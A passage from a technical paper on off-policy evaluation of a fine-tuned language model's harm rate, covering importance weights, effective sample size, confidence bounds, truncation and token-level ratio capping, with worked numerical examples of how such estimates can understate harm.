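A per-token KL figure means little for this purpose until it is multiplied by the length of the response to give the total divergence, L. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token is negligible at 500 tokens, where exp(L) is about 1.6, but exp(L) rises to about 8 at 2,048 tokens and about 217,000 at 12,288 tokens.

The same arithmetic gives the largest average divergence per token that a given number of reference responses could handle:

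| Response length (tokens) | With 10,000 reference responses | With 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.092 nats per token | 0.138 |
| 500 | 0.018 | 0.028 |
| 2,048 | 0.0045 | 0.0067 |
| 12,288 | 0.00075 | 0.0011 |

Collecting a hundred times as many responses raises the limit by only 50%. The real limits are lower, because an accurate estimate requires more than exp(L) responses.

### How far training moves a model

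No single value of L describes a type of training, because the distance depends on the number of updates, the learning rate, the length of the responses and any penalty for moving away from the reference. Papers on reasoning training often leave out that penalty, so nothing directly limits how far the model ends up from where it started. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tried a small penalty on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning grade-school maths. It lowered the model's best accuracy and did not stop training from eventually collapsing, so they trained without it.

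These papers mostly measure the distance between a model and a recent copy of itself. In *PipelineRL*, Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025) saved a 7-billion-parameter model after each of 222 training updates on maths problems and compared versions up to 32 updates apart, on responses of up to 2,048 tokens. The KL divergence grew with the number of updates between versions, whether the comparison started from checkpoint 0, 100 or 190. Their main training runs lasted 1,000 updates, so a harm evaluation would have to estimate the final model's harm from the outputs of a model 1,000 updates earlier.

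Changes in measured behaviour do put a floor under L. Turning a response into a verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect" can only lose information, so the divergence between the two models' verdicts is at most L. On an arithmetic task called Countdown, Huang and colleagues' base model scored 1.6%, and the model after ordinary training scored 38.4%. If both scores come from the same sampling settings, then

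L ≥ 0.384 × log(0.384/0.016) + 0.616 × log(0.616/0.984) ≈ 0.93 nats

The true value could be far higher. In the running example, harm rates of 0.01 and 0.04 give a floor of only 0.026 nats at any length, while L at 500 tokens is 22.2. So although a large change in behaviour shows that two models are far apart, a small change doesn't show that they are close.

### Effective sample sizes in training runs

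Researchers who train models on slightly outdated responses usually report the effective sample size instead of L. It is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

If all n weights are equal, the result is n. Four responses with weights 7, 1, 1 and 1 give 100/52, or about 1.9, so they are worth roughly two equally weighted responses. Papers often divide this result by n to get a share between 0 and 1.

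Huang and colleagues computed this share from whole-response weights on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. When the model learned from its own current responses, the share was 1.0 for maths and Countdown answers of up to 2,048 tokens. It was 0.55 for tasks in which the model called external tools, with responses of up to 12,288 tokens. If the log weights follow a bell curve, a share of 0.55 corresponds to an L of about 0.3 nats, or roughly 0.00002 nats per token for full-length responses. A difference too small to notice in any one token can therefore effectively reduce the sample by nearly half.

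The share fell further when the responses came from older copies. In a maths run by Huang and colleagues that used responses up to ten updates old, the share declined and then collapsed, after which the KL divergence from the older copy jumped and accuracy dropped. The share stayed high when they shrank the updates on unreliable batches and changed the reward baseline, so ten updates don't always ruin the weights. Part of the collapse therefore came from unstable training, which moves a model unusually far in a few steps. Even so, the finished model in these runs was 400 updates from its reference.

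Piché and colleagues found a similar pattern with batches of 1,024 responses. They compared their method, which updates the model while it is still generating responses, with the conventional approach of generating a large set of responses and then training on it for several updates. Their method had about the same effective sample size as the conventional approach with 8 updates per set. When the conventional approach used 16 updates, and especially 32, its effective sample size dropped as training went on. Their formula doesn't make clear whether the weights are for tokens or whole responses, and what the result means for evaluation depends heavily on which it is.

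Fakoor and colleagues state that their figures are for tokens. They pool the token ratios in a batch without multiplying them, so a longer response does not by itself lower the result. In the running example, the token-level share is 0.9 at any length, while the whole-response share at 500 tokens is about 10⁻²³ in the limit of a very large sample. A high token-level share in a training log is therefore not evidence that an evaluator can reweight whole responses.

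### When one model has two sets of probabilities

Piché and colleagues say that the effective sample size of fresh, on-policy data, expressed as a share, is exactly 1. Huang and colleagues measured a lower share, 0.55, partly because the two programs, or engines, that train a model and generate its text differ slightly in their arithmetic. Han and Hu give Megatron-LM as an example of a training engine and vLLM as an example of a generation engine.

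Huang and colleagues attribute shares below 1 to such differences and to the finite sample size. If the errors were independent from token to token, a typical error of 0.7% in each ratio would lower the share to 0.55 over 12,288 tokens, but only to about 0.98 over 500. The runs with a share of 1.0 had shorter responses, but they also used different tasks, different processors and smaller batches, so length may not fully explain the higher share. Landesberg and Narayan's clone had an even lower share, about 26%.

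Hardware and number formats can widen the gap. Huang and colleagues deliberately ran one set of experiments on an older type of processor, on which earlier researchers had seen larger discrepancies and had seen training collapse even without outdated data. Fakoor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format while generating its responses in a faster 8-bit one. With a standard training method, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition fell from 15.4% at iteration 15 to 0.2% at iteration 30, although none of the data were outdated. A smaller model showed no such decline. These were single runs without reported effective sample sizes, so they are evidence that the mismatch can matter but don't measure the weights.

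If a developer logs responses from an 8-bit server and later scores them with 16-bit training code, the weights have the wrong denominators. Recording the probabilities while the server generates the text is safer. The numerator should come from the configuration that users will get.

Recorded probabilities can be wrong too. Fakoor and colleagues sampled responses at temperatures of 0.6 and 1.2, but their engine recorded the probabilities from before temperature was applied. They point out that the token ratios and the effective sample size did not reflect the temperature adjustment.

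The same mistake would badly distort a harm estimate. Suppose the reference in the running example writes its responses at a temperature of 0.6, which lowers the probability of a risky token from 0.1 to about 0.025, but the log still records 0.1. The developer then evaluates an exact copy of the reference. Users will run the copy at a temperature of 1, where its harm rate is 0.01. The copy's probabilities match the logged ones, so every weight is 1 and the estimate averages 0.0006, one sixteenth of the true rate. Scoring a copy is a good test for differences between engines, but it does not detect this mistake, so the developer also has to check the sampling settings.

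### Why a small error bar proves little

The most familiar check on an average is its standard error. For the plain estimate of any function f of the response, the usual estimate of its variance from n reference responses is

vₙ(f) = (f₁²w₁² + … + fₙ²wₙ²)/n² − (plain estimate)²/n

and the standard error is the square root. Small weights make it small too: for a typical batch of 10,000 responses of 500 tokens in the example, the average weight comes out at about 0.006 with a standard error of 0.004, when the correct answer is 1.

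Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this weakness is general. Their Theorem 2.1 shows that for any tolerance ε, there is a sample size n, depending only on ε, at which vₙ(f) falls below ε with probability at least 1 − 4ε. This holds for every pair of distributions that satisfies full support and every f whose root mean square under the target is at most 1. But the sample size actually needed depends on L, which can be arbitrarily large. A developer who stops once the variance looks small enough will therefore stop far too early for some pairs of models.

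The theorem is a proof of principle. For ε = 0.1, its upper bound on n is about 2 × 10³⁰³, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say it is unclear whether a more reasonable bound exists. They also haven't proved that self-normalised versions of the check fail in the same way. Still, their argument shows that the variance vₙ(f) is small when the estimate is accurate but can also be small when it isn't.

### Other warning signs

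Better checks use only the weights, so a developer can run them on as many unjudged reference responses as the text-generation budget allows.

The effective sample size is useful for detecting when a few weights dominate. In the typical batch of 10,000 responses of 500 tokens, it is about 3, which is too low to ignore. But it can be misleadingly high, because a finite batch can miss rare items with very large ratios, as Fakoor and colleagues note. It also doesn't change when every weight is multiplied by the same constant, so it would not reveal the shortfall in the earlier top-p example, where all the weights were 0.64.

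Even when computed correctly, the effective sample size can overstate how accurate a harm estimate is. Huang and colleagues present it as a guide to the variance when the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged. After harmful fine-tuning, that relationship may be strong. In the running example, 100 two-token responses have an effective sample size of about 81. But the harmful responses are the ones with a weight of 4, and the self-normalised estimate is only about as accurate as one from judging 26 of the fine-tuned model's own responses.

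Chatterjee and Diaconis propose a different check, the largest weight divided by the sum of all the weights. They average this share over repeated batches and suggest a threshold such as 0.01. A share below 0.01 in a batch guarantees an effective sample size of at least 100. In the 500-token example, the largest weight is typically about half the total, so the sample fails the check, as it should. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the average share must become small if importance sampling is working. The converse holds only under extra conditions, and they give a counterexample to the general case.

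Suppose the reference produces N responses with equal probability, while the fine-tuned model writes one particular response about half the time and spreads the rest evenly. Until the sample includes that response, every weight is ½. The largest share is then 1/n and the effective sample size is n, the best possible value for each.

The average weight reveals this problem because it is 0.5 when it should be 1. But an average can be near 1 by chance. In the 500-token example, about one batch in 110 contains a response with exactly 84 risky tokens, whose weight is about 10,000. That response brings the average over the batch's 10,000 responses to about 1 and accounts for nearly all of it. The largest share of the total weight held by one response reveals the problem in such a batch, so an evaluator should check both the average and the largest share.

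Statisticians also fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter k describes how slowly the tail falls off, with the chance of a weight above z shrinking roughly like z^(−1/k). A k of ½ or more would mean infinite variance, and a k of 1 or more would also mean an infinite mean. Near the top of a typical batch in the 500-token example, responses with one more risky token have 2.25 times the weight and are about 0.6 times as common, which gives a k of about 1.6.

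The warning is correct, even though the true mean is exactly 1 and no weight can exceed 2⁵⁰⁰. The fit describes only the part of the tail that the sample covers. If a model has learned a separate kind of response that the sample doesn't contain, the observed tail won't show it.

Rare harm of this kind can get past every check. Suppose the reference writes a certain harmful response once in a million times and is otherwise harmless. The fine-tuned model writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference. L is only 0.08 nats, so exp(L) is about 1.1. With probability 99%, a batch of 10,000 reference responses doesn't contain the harmful one, and every weight is 0.99. The table compares this with the earlier cases, all for 10,000 responses:

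| Batch | Average weight | Effective sample size | Largest share | Estimate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500-token example, typical batch | 0.006 | about 3 | about half | usually below 0.001; truth 0.04 |
| Same example, one response with 84 risky tokens | about 1 | about 1 | 99% | depends on one verdict; truth 0.04 |
| Harmful response missing from the sample | 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0; truth 0.01 |
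| Clone, temperature recorded wrongly | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 0.0006; truth 0.01 |

In the third row, the only sign of the missing response is an average weight of 0.99, and numerical noise would hide it on real models. In Huang and colleagues' tool-use runs, the weights varied enough to reduce the effective sample size to 55% of the batch. With that much variation, the average over 10,000 responses would have a standard error of about 0.009, so a shortfall of 0.01 would be indistinguishable from chance. The weights would also be the same if the missing response were harmless.

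## From weighted samples to a guaranteed upper limit on harm

A batch of reference responses can pass every check on its weights and still contain none of the responses that make the fine-tuned model harmful. A developer who wants assurance despite this needs a high-confidence upper limit U, which falls below the true harm rate H(π) with probability at most δ. Always reporting U = 1 meets this definition but gives no information about the harm rate, so statisticians call such a limit vacuous. It is hard to get U well below 1 and still meet the definition.

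### Hoeffding, Bernstein, Student and the bootstrap

The usual methods add a margin to the plain estimate. The weighted verdict on one response is X = w × h, and b is the largest value X can take.

Hoeffding's inequality needs only independent responses and a known b:

H(π) ≤ average of X + b × √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

It allows for the worst spread that the range permits, even when the data hardly vary. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, makes the same assumptions but uses the sample variance V:

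H(π) ≤ average of X + √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) + 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) point out in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* that the range term, the last part of the bound, divides b by n, whereas Hoeffding's inequality divides b by √n, so a wide range loosens the bound less.

Neither Student's t nor the bootstrap needs b. Student's t adds a multiple of the standard error to the estimate, about 1.65 for large samples at δ = 0.05, and assumes that the average of X roughly follows a bell curve. *Bootstrapping with Models* (Hanna, Stone and Niekum, 2017) describes the bootstrap procedure, which draws n responses from the sample with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The upper limit at δ = 0.05 is the 95th percentile of the recomputed estimates. The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the distribution it came from.

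Here is what the four methods give in the running example, where the true harm rate is 0.04:

| Method | 2 tokens, 100 responses, none harmful | 2 tokens, 10,000 responses, 100 harmful | 500 tokens, 10,000 responses, typical batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 0.49 | 0.089 | 4 × 10¹⁴⁸ |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.35 | 0.054 | 3 × 10¹⁴⁷ |
| Student's t | 0 | 0.047 | below 0.003 |
| Bootstrap | 0 | 0.047 | below 0.02 |

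The first two methods never exceed their stated failure rate, but at 500 tokens the largest possible weight is 2⁵⁰⁰, which makes their limits too large to be useful. The other two give plausible limits that fail more often than they should. With 100 two-token responses, the t limit fails 37% of the time instead of 5%, because it is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful response. At 1,000 responses, the failure rate falls to about 7% because the distribution of the average is close to a bell curve.

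At 500 tokens, the distribution of the average is far from a bell curve. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising on the Bing search engine, warns that when weights have heavy tails, convergence to the bell curve may be too slow to justify intervals that assume it. For data that are never negative, the standard error cannot exceed the average, so the t limit is at most about 2.65 times the plain estimate. In more than nine batches out of ten, the plain estimate is below 0.001, which puts the nominal 95% t limit below 0.003. The bootstrap limit is also too low in those batches. The resampled averages are never negative and their mean is the original estimate, so at most one in twenty can reach 20 times that estimate. This keeps the bootstrap limit below 0.02, which is still short of 0.04.

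A refinement, the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, picks a different percentile to allow for skew. Hanna and colleagues say it can correct for the heavy upper tail of weighted returns. But it still takes its limit from the resampled averages, which are all zero if every weighted verdict in the sample is zero.

### Truncation in the literature on reward

Researchers working on reward met the same absurd ranges and found a way round them. They wanted a lower limit, to show that a new policy would earn at least some amount. Thomas and colleagues observed that cutting off the upper tail of a distribution can only lower its average. So they replaced every weighted return above a ceiling c by c, and applied the empirical Bernstein bound to what was left:

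reward ≥ average of min(X, c) − √( 2V ln(2/δ) / n ) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

V is now the variance of the truncated values, and c has taken the place of b.

The test case was mountain car, a standard simulation in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, with 100,000 recorded runs of 20 steps. Rewards lay between 0 and 1. The weighted returns averaged 0.191, and the largest observed was around 316, though they could have reached about 10⁹·⁴. Hoeffding's inequality gave a 95% lower limit of −5,831,000, and the unmodified empirical Bernstein bound gave −129,703. An older inequality by Anderson, whose lower limit depends on the largest observed value rather than the largest possible one, gave 0.055. Truncating the weighted returns gave 0.154, with the best ceiling at around 100.

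The proof requires the developer to fix the ceiling c before seeing the data used to compute the limit. Thomas and colleagues used a twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to compute the limit. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* instead sets its ceiling at the fifth-largest weight in the sample, which it describes in a footnote as a slight abuse of the theory.

Even with truncation, these limits need a lot of data. In a simulator trained on a large company's website traffic, the old advertising policy produced 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 steps and the new one produced 0.086. Certifying the improvement with 95% confidence required records of 2 million visitors. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) compared its own method with the truncated limit and found that the limit stayed near zero on small samples.

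The field moved towards approximations because strict limits need so much data. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015), the user chooses a performance level and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that level with probability at most δ. According to Hanna and colleagues, bootstrap limits from the same work needed about a tenth of the data that concentration inequalities did. Hanna and colleagues then reduced the amount of data further by adding learned models of the environment, but they called bootstrap limits only "semi-safe" because they carry no guarantee for a finite sample. Jiang and Li also say that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead. Such approximations are often reasonable for a lower limit on reward, where an underestimate is the cautious error, but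 not for an upper limit on harm.

### The same truncation applied to harm

Truncating the sequence weight at c lowers the average of a harm verdict for exactly the same reason that it lowers the average of a reward:

E_π₀[min(w, c) × h] ≤ H(π)

An upper limit on the left-hand side is therefore not an upper limit on H(π), however carefully the developer computes it.

In the running example with 500-token responses and c = 100, the truncated average is about 0.00025, less than a hundredth of the true harm rate of 0.04. If a developer applies the empirical Bernstein bound to the truncated values from a million judged reference responses, the range term falls below 0.001, the variance is small, and the 95% upper limit is about 0.0014. The reference model's harm rate is 0.01, so the developer would wrongly report that fine-tuning had cut harm by at least 85%. More responses would move the limit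 even further from the true rate, because it converges on the truncated average.

The untruncated methods were much more conservative because they had to allow for a harmful response with a weight of 2⁵⁰⁰ that might be missing from the sample. Truncation removes that possibility from the calculation, but the fine-tuned model could still produce such a response.

### Bounding the harmless responses from below

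The repair is to turn the question round and estimate how often the fine-tuned model is harmless. Harmlessness behaves like a reward, so truncation errs in the safe direction:

1 − H(π) = E_π₀[w × (1 − h)] ≥ E_π₀[min(w, c) × (1 − h)]

The developer computes a lower limit G on the right-hand side, using the truncated bound from the previous section with w × (1 − h) in place of X. If G is below the true average with probability at least 1 − δ, then

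U = 1 − G

is at or above H(π) with the same probability.

This works because the weights average exactly 1 over all the reference's possible responses, which is the outside knowledge the plain estimate lacked. The limit treats all of the fine-tuned model's probability as harmful unless harmless reference responses account for it. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* reaches an equivalent formula by starting from the average outcome instead of the harmless average. It sets any weight that reaches the ceiling to zero (truncation would set it to c), estimates the average outcome from the remaining responses, and adds the largest possible outcome times the missing weight. For a verdict of 0 or 1, that sum equals one minus the harmless average computed with the same weights.

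The inequality above still holds when the reference model cannot produce some responses, so the guarantee does too. In the earlier top-p example, every reference response was "safe, safe" with weight 0.64, and the plain estimate was 0. The repaired limit from 10,000 such responses is about 0.36, which is valid but far above the true value of 0.04.

It also works in the earlier case of a rare harmful response that no diagnostic detected. In that case, all 10,000 responses in a typical batch are harmless and each has a weight of 0.99. With c = 1, the empirical Bernstein limit is 0.01 for the missing weight plus 0.0009 for the range term. The total is about 0.011, just above the true rate of 0.01.

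The guarantee depends on accurate probabilities. In the earlier example of a clone whose log recorded the wrong temperature, all the weights are 1 and nothing appears to be missing, so the repaired limit would be about 0.002, below the true rate of 0.01.

### What the repair costs

With unlimited data, the repaired limit doesn't converge on H(π) but on

1 − E_π₀[min(w, c) × (1 − h)] = H(π) + E_π₀[max(w − c, 0) × (1 − h)]

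The second term on the right is the amount truncation adds to the limit, which is the excess weight above c on harmless responses. A typical response from the fine-tuned model has a log weight near L. When log c is well below L, nearly all of the weight on harmless responses is excess, so this term approaches 1 − H(π) and the limit approaches 1. For 500-token responses with c = 100, the truncated weights average about 0.01, so the limit settles at about 0.99, whereas the unsafe version of the same calculation gave 0.0014.

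Raising c reduces this cost but enlarges the range term. Suppose L = 10 and the developer sets c = exp(10), or about 22,000, with δ = 0.05. For the range term alone to fall to 0.01,

n ≈ 7 × 22,026 × ln(40) / (3 × 0.01) ≈ 19 million

And this ceiling still discards part of the fine-tuned model's probability, because roughly half of what the model writes has a log weight above L. In the running example L reaches 10 at 225 tokens, which gives these figures for three ceilings:

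| Ceiling c | Responses for a range term of 0.01 | Limit with unlimited data (truth 0.04) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86,000 | 0.82 |
| 22,000 | 19 million | 0.43 |
| 1 billion | 860 billion | 0.05 |

No row is usable. With the low ceiling, the developer could collect enough judged responses, but the resulting limit is almost uninformative. An informative limit would require more judged responses than anyone will ever collect. This is true even for responses of about two paragraphs from a model that has changed only moderately.

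A developer can calculate a minimum for the repaired limit before any responses are judged. Since w × (1 − h) is never larger than w, the limit cannot fall below one minus the average truncated weight in the sample. If 10,000 unjudged responses have an average weight of 0.006, the limit will be at least 0.994 whatever the verdicts are. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* uses the same split between missing weight and statistical margin to decide what data to collect next. If a lot of weight is missing, the old system explored the wrong region, and the data should be collected differently. If little weight is missing but the statistical margin is wide, more data of the same kind will help.

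The method works when the weights are not extreme. The Bing researchers randomised the minimum score an advertisement needed for a prominent position, recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks, and predicted what would happen if they changed that threshold. They checked one prediction against a separate group of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, and it matched closely. But each weight in that experiment was a single ratio, for the one random number drawn per page, while the weight for a 500-token response is the product of 500 ratios.

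Testing several candidate models on one set of responses also increases the number of responses needed, though by much less than long responses do. If a developer evaluates 20 checkpoints and releases the one with the lowest limit, a 5% error rate for each limit no longer guarantees a 5% error rate for the selected one. The standard remedy is to give each candidate an error rate of δ/20. This raises the ln(2/δ) term from 3.7 to 6.7, so the 19 million responses become about 34 million. Reusing responses across many candidates therefore scales well in the cases where it works at all.

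### Newer limits without a ceiling

Choosing c is awkward, and later work has tried to do without it. *A lower confidence sequence for the changing mean* (Mineiro, 2022) constructs a lower limit on the average of nonnegative observations. It requires that average to be at most 1 but does not limit how large a single observation may be. The method multiplies one factor per observation. If a proposed value for the average is correct, the product is unlikely ever to become large, so a large product is a reason to reject that value. Each factor grows only in proportion to its observation, whereas older bounds include a penalty proportional to the observation's square, so one enormous weight loosens the new limit much less.

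In one of Mineiro's simulations, the weights had infinite variance, and a single large value at around the 100,000th observation undid all the earlier convergence of an empirical Bernstein limit, while Mineiro's new limit kept converging. The new limit is also valid at every sample size at once, so a developer can keep adding responses and stop as soon as the limit is good enough. To get an upper limit, Mineiro applies the method to w × (1 − h) and subtracts the result from 1.

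No such method can make up for weight missing from the sample. Mineiro's lower limit is always below the sample average, so on a typical batch of 10,000 responses of 500 tokens, with an average weight of 0.006, the upper limit on harm is still above 0.99. Bahadur and Savage showed that without some restriction on the distribution, nobody can compute a useful limit on an average from data alone, because an unseen value of tiny probability could be large enough to change the average. Mineiro's method avoids this problem only because the average cannot exceed 1.

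*Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) instead assumes a bound on the variance, and mentions off-policy evaluation as a use. Language models satisfy this assumption because the weights have a finite maximum. But at 500 tokens in the running example, the variance of w × h is about 10²², and a limit that allows for that much variance has no practical use.

One might hope that self-normalising would help, given that the estimate then always lies between 0 and 1. Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a lower limit on reward of this kind. With probability at least 1 − 2e^(−x), for x ≥ 2,

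reward ≥ B × (self-normalised estimate − ε) − √( x / (2n) )

with zero in place of any negative quantity. The margin ε depends on how unevenly the weights are spread, much as the effective sample size does, and B is a factor of at most 1 that corrects for bias. An evaluator can compute both by simulating fresh actions from the old policy, with no further feedback. For text that would mean sampling and scoring more reference responses without judging them.

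In a synthetic test with 10,000 observations and an effective sample size of 655, this limit was tighter than three alternatives for error rates up to 10%, and it stayed below the true value in all 100 repetitions. A fourth alternative, which is valid only as the sample size approaches infinity, came closer to the true value but exceeded it too often.

Two obstacles prevent the theorem from being used for harm. First, the original proof contained a mistake, and the corrected theorem applies only if exactly one action in each situation earns the reward, as in classification with a single right label. A prompt has a great many harmless responses, so the theorem does not cover a judge of harm. Kuzborskij and colleagues say that an upper limit should be possible in principle but do not derive one. Second, even if someone extended the proof, the limit would be vacuous on long responses, because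 with an effective sample size of about 3, ε is greater than 1 and the lower limit is zero.

Kuzborskij and colleagues also tested a smoother alternative to truncation, which adds a small constant such as 1/√n to the denominator of each weight. This suits problems with a few dozen actions, but it would be useless for whole responses, because the probability of any particular 500-token response is so much smaller than the constant that every weight would become practically zero.

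If the judge grades severity instead of answering yes or no, *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) provides guaranteed bounds on the whole distribution of scores, which would let a developer calculate an upper limit on how often the worst scores occur. The method uses the same importance weights, so it has the same problem with long responses.

### Testing whether harm has increased

Often the developer only needs evidence that H(π) ≤ H(π₀). One approach is to compute a separate confidence interval for each model's harm, and accept the new model only if its upper limit is no higher than the old model's lower limit. If each interval fails with probability at most δ, this rule accepts a worse model with probability at most 2δ. Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, apply the equivalent rule for reward to search rankings and text classification,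 switching to a new policy only when its lower limit is at least the old policy's upper limit.

The range in their bound is the largest reward divided by the smallest probability that the old policy gives any action. This range is manageable when there are few actions, but in the running example the reference writes 500 risky tokens in a row with probability 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, so the range is at least 10⁵⁰⁰ times the largest reward.

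Two separate intervals also don't account for both estimates coming from the same responses. We can instead estimate the change in harm directly by averaging (w − 1) × h over the reference responses. If fine-tuning barely changed the model, w is close to 1, so each term is close to zero and most of the sampling noise cancels. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* describes the general form of this estimator, for comparing any two altered versions of a system.

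The table shows how close to 1 the weights have to be. It keeps the reference model's risky-token probability at 0.1 and varies the fine-tuned model's, for 500-token responses with all the ratios included. It compares the weighted estimate with judging n fresh responses from the fine-tuned model and subtracting the harm rate among n reference responses from theirs.

| Fine-tuned risky-token probability | L (nats) | True increase in harm | Variance × n, reweighted | Variance × n, fresh |
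|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 0.07 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 | 0.021 |
| 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.0021 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 0.12 | 1.05 | 0.0044 | 0.17 | 0.024 |
| 0.2 | 22.2 | 0.03 | about 10²² | 0.048 |

In the first row, the reweighted difference needs about a tenth as many responses as the fresh comparison, and the developer already has them. This is the best case for off-policy evaluation of harm, and it makes the method worth serious consideration for a light fine-tune or two neighbouring checkpoints. The advantage is gone once L reaches 1 nat over the whole response.

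These variances describe the accuracy of an estimate, and a guarantee costs more. The terms (w − 1) × h still have an enormous range, and truncating them would again understate the increase in harm. The repair carries over. Because w − 1 averages zero over all responses, the increase in harm equals the shortfall of weight on harmless ones:

H(π) − H(π₀) = E_π₀[(1 − w) × (1 − h)] ≤ E_π₀[(1 − min(w, c)) × (1 − h)]

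An upper limit on the right-hand side is a valid upper limit on the increase. But the noise, which previously came only from the harmful 1% of responses, now comes from the harmless 99%. For the lightly changed model in the first row, the variance rises from 0.0019/n to about 0.15/n, which is seven times the variance of the fresh comparison.

Truncation has almost no effect in this case, because hardly any weights exceed a ceiling of 5. With that ceiling and δ = 0.05, the empirical Bernstein margin falls to 0.01 at about 18,500 judged reference responses. The reference's harm rate is 0.01, so a fine-tuned model that produced no harm at all would improve on it by only the size of that margin. Certifying a smaller improvement, or certifying that a slightly safer model is no more harmful than the reference, takes correspondingly more responses.

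## Truncating or averaging the weights token by token

Researchers who train language models on slightly outdated responses also face products of token ratios that can grow very large. Most of them instead cap each ratio before multiplying, add the ratios, or take their geometric mean. An evaluator could use any of these in place of the sequence weight w, but the average would then estimate something other than the fine-tuned model's harm rate.

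*VESPO* gives a way to work out what an average with altered weights estimates. If the evaluator gives each response some positive weight φ in place of w, the self-normalised average over the reference's responses converges to the harm rate of a model that writes each response with probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × φ. That model is the fine-tuned model if φ = w. Otherwise it is usually neither the fine-tuned model nor the reference.

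The table shows the harm estimate each weight gives in the running example, where the true harm rate is 0.04 and the reference model's is 0.01. These are the estimates the evaluator would get with unlimited data.

| Weight | Weight of the harmful two-token response | Estimate, 2 tokens | Estimate, 100 tokens | Variance × n, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact product | 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 4,900 |
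| Additive | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Geometric mean | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0098 | 0.0095 |
| Ratios capped at 1.2, plain | 1.44 | 0.0144 | 0.000004 | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Ratios capped at 1.2, self-normalised | 1.44 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.08 |

All the substitutes have far less variance than the exact product, but their estimates are too low. For comparison, judging n of the fine-tuned model's own responses gives an unbiased estimate with a variance of 0.038/n.

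### Capping each ratio

Capped token ratios appear in V-trace, a method from *IMPALA* (2018), a system that trains an agent on experience collected by other copies of it. V-trace replaces any ratio above a ceiling c with c. According to *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the purpose is to reduce variance, but the ceiling also changes which policy the method evaluates. That policy gives each token the probability

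min(c × π₀, π) / (sum of min(c × π₀, π) over all tokens)

With c = 1.2 in the example, the risky token gets min(0.12, 0.2) = 0.12 and the safe token gets min(1.08, 0.8) = 0.8. Dividing by their sum, 0.92, gives the risky token a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.2 in the fine-tuned model. The capped model's harm rate is 0.13², or about 0.017.

The plain estimate doesn't include the division, so its average weight shrinks by 8% with each token. After 100 tokens, the average weight is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0002, and the harm estimate has fallen to about 4 in a million.

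Self-normalising makes up for this loss in the example because the loss is the same at every position. In real text, the ceiling removes more weight at positions where fine-tuning changed the model more. Responses containing passages where the model changed a lot therefore get too little weight, even after self-normalising.

*IMPALA* describes the capped policy as somewhere between the old policy and the new one, and notes that a ceiling close to zero gives the old policy's value. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Stochastic Approximation Using Smooth Convex Envelopes* (2020) shows that the resulting error is at most 2/(1 − β)² times the largest difference between the capped and new policies' action probabilities. The discount factor β sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A harm verdict counts in full however long the response is, so β = 1 and the bound is infinite.

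The capped estimate can be wrong even when the usual diagnostics look good. With 10,000 reference responses of 100 tokens, the self-normalised version has an effective sample size of about 3,600 and a standard error of about 0.003, yet the true harm rate is about eight standard errors above the estimate. The average capped weight of 0.0002 is a sign of trouble, but an evaluator who has just capped the ratios expects an average below 1.

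Fakoor and colleagues set the ceiling to the token-level effective sample size as a share of the batch, which is 0.9 in the example. If an evaluator multiplied ratios capped at 0.9, a risky token would contribute 0.9 and a safe one 0.89, so the weights would barely distinguish the two. The self-normalised harm estimate would be 0.0102, almost the same as the reference's own rate. The ceiling falls as the two models diverge. This is sensible in training, where very outdated data can do damage, but in evaluation it hides the largest changes.

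### Why a cap hides added harm

A token's ratio can exceed a ceiling above 1 only if fine-tuning made the token more likely. If the new harm depends on such tokens, the ceiling lowers the weight of the responses that would reveal that harm.

Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that a typical range of 0.8 to 1.2 for a token's probability ratio slows the learning of rare tokens during training and allows large changes in the probability of common ones. In one of their examples, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, giving a ratio of 100, far above the range. In the other, the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, giving a ratio of 0.81, which is inside the range even though far more probability has moved.

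Suppose that, in the second case, the common token opens a refusal and every other opening token leads to a harmful response. The harm rate has then risen from 0.01 to 0.20. If each of those other tokens has become 20 times as likely, capping the opening token's ratio at 1.2 gives a plain estimate of 0.012, or about 0.015 after self-normalising. The evaluator would miss nearly all of the increase in harm.

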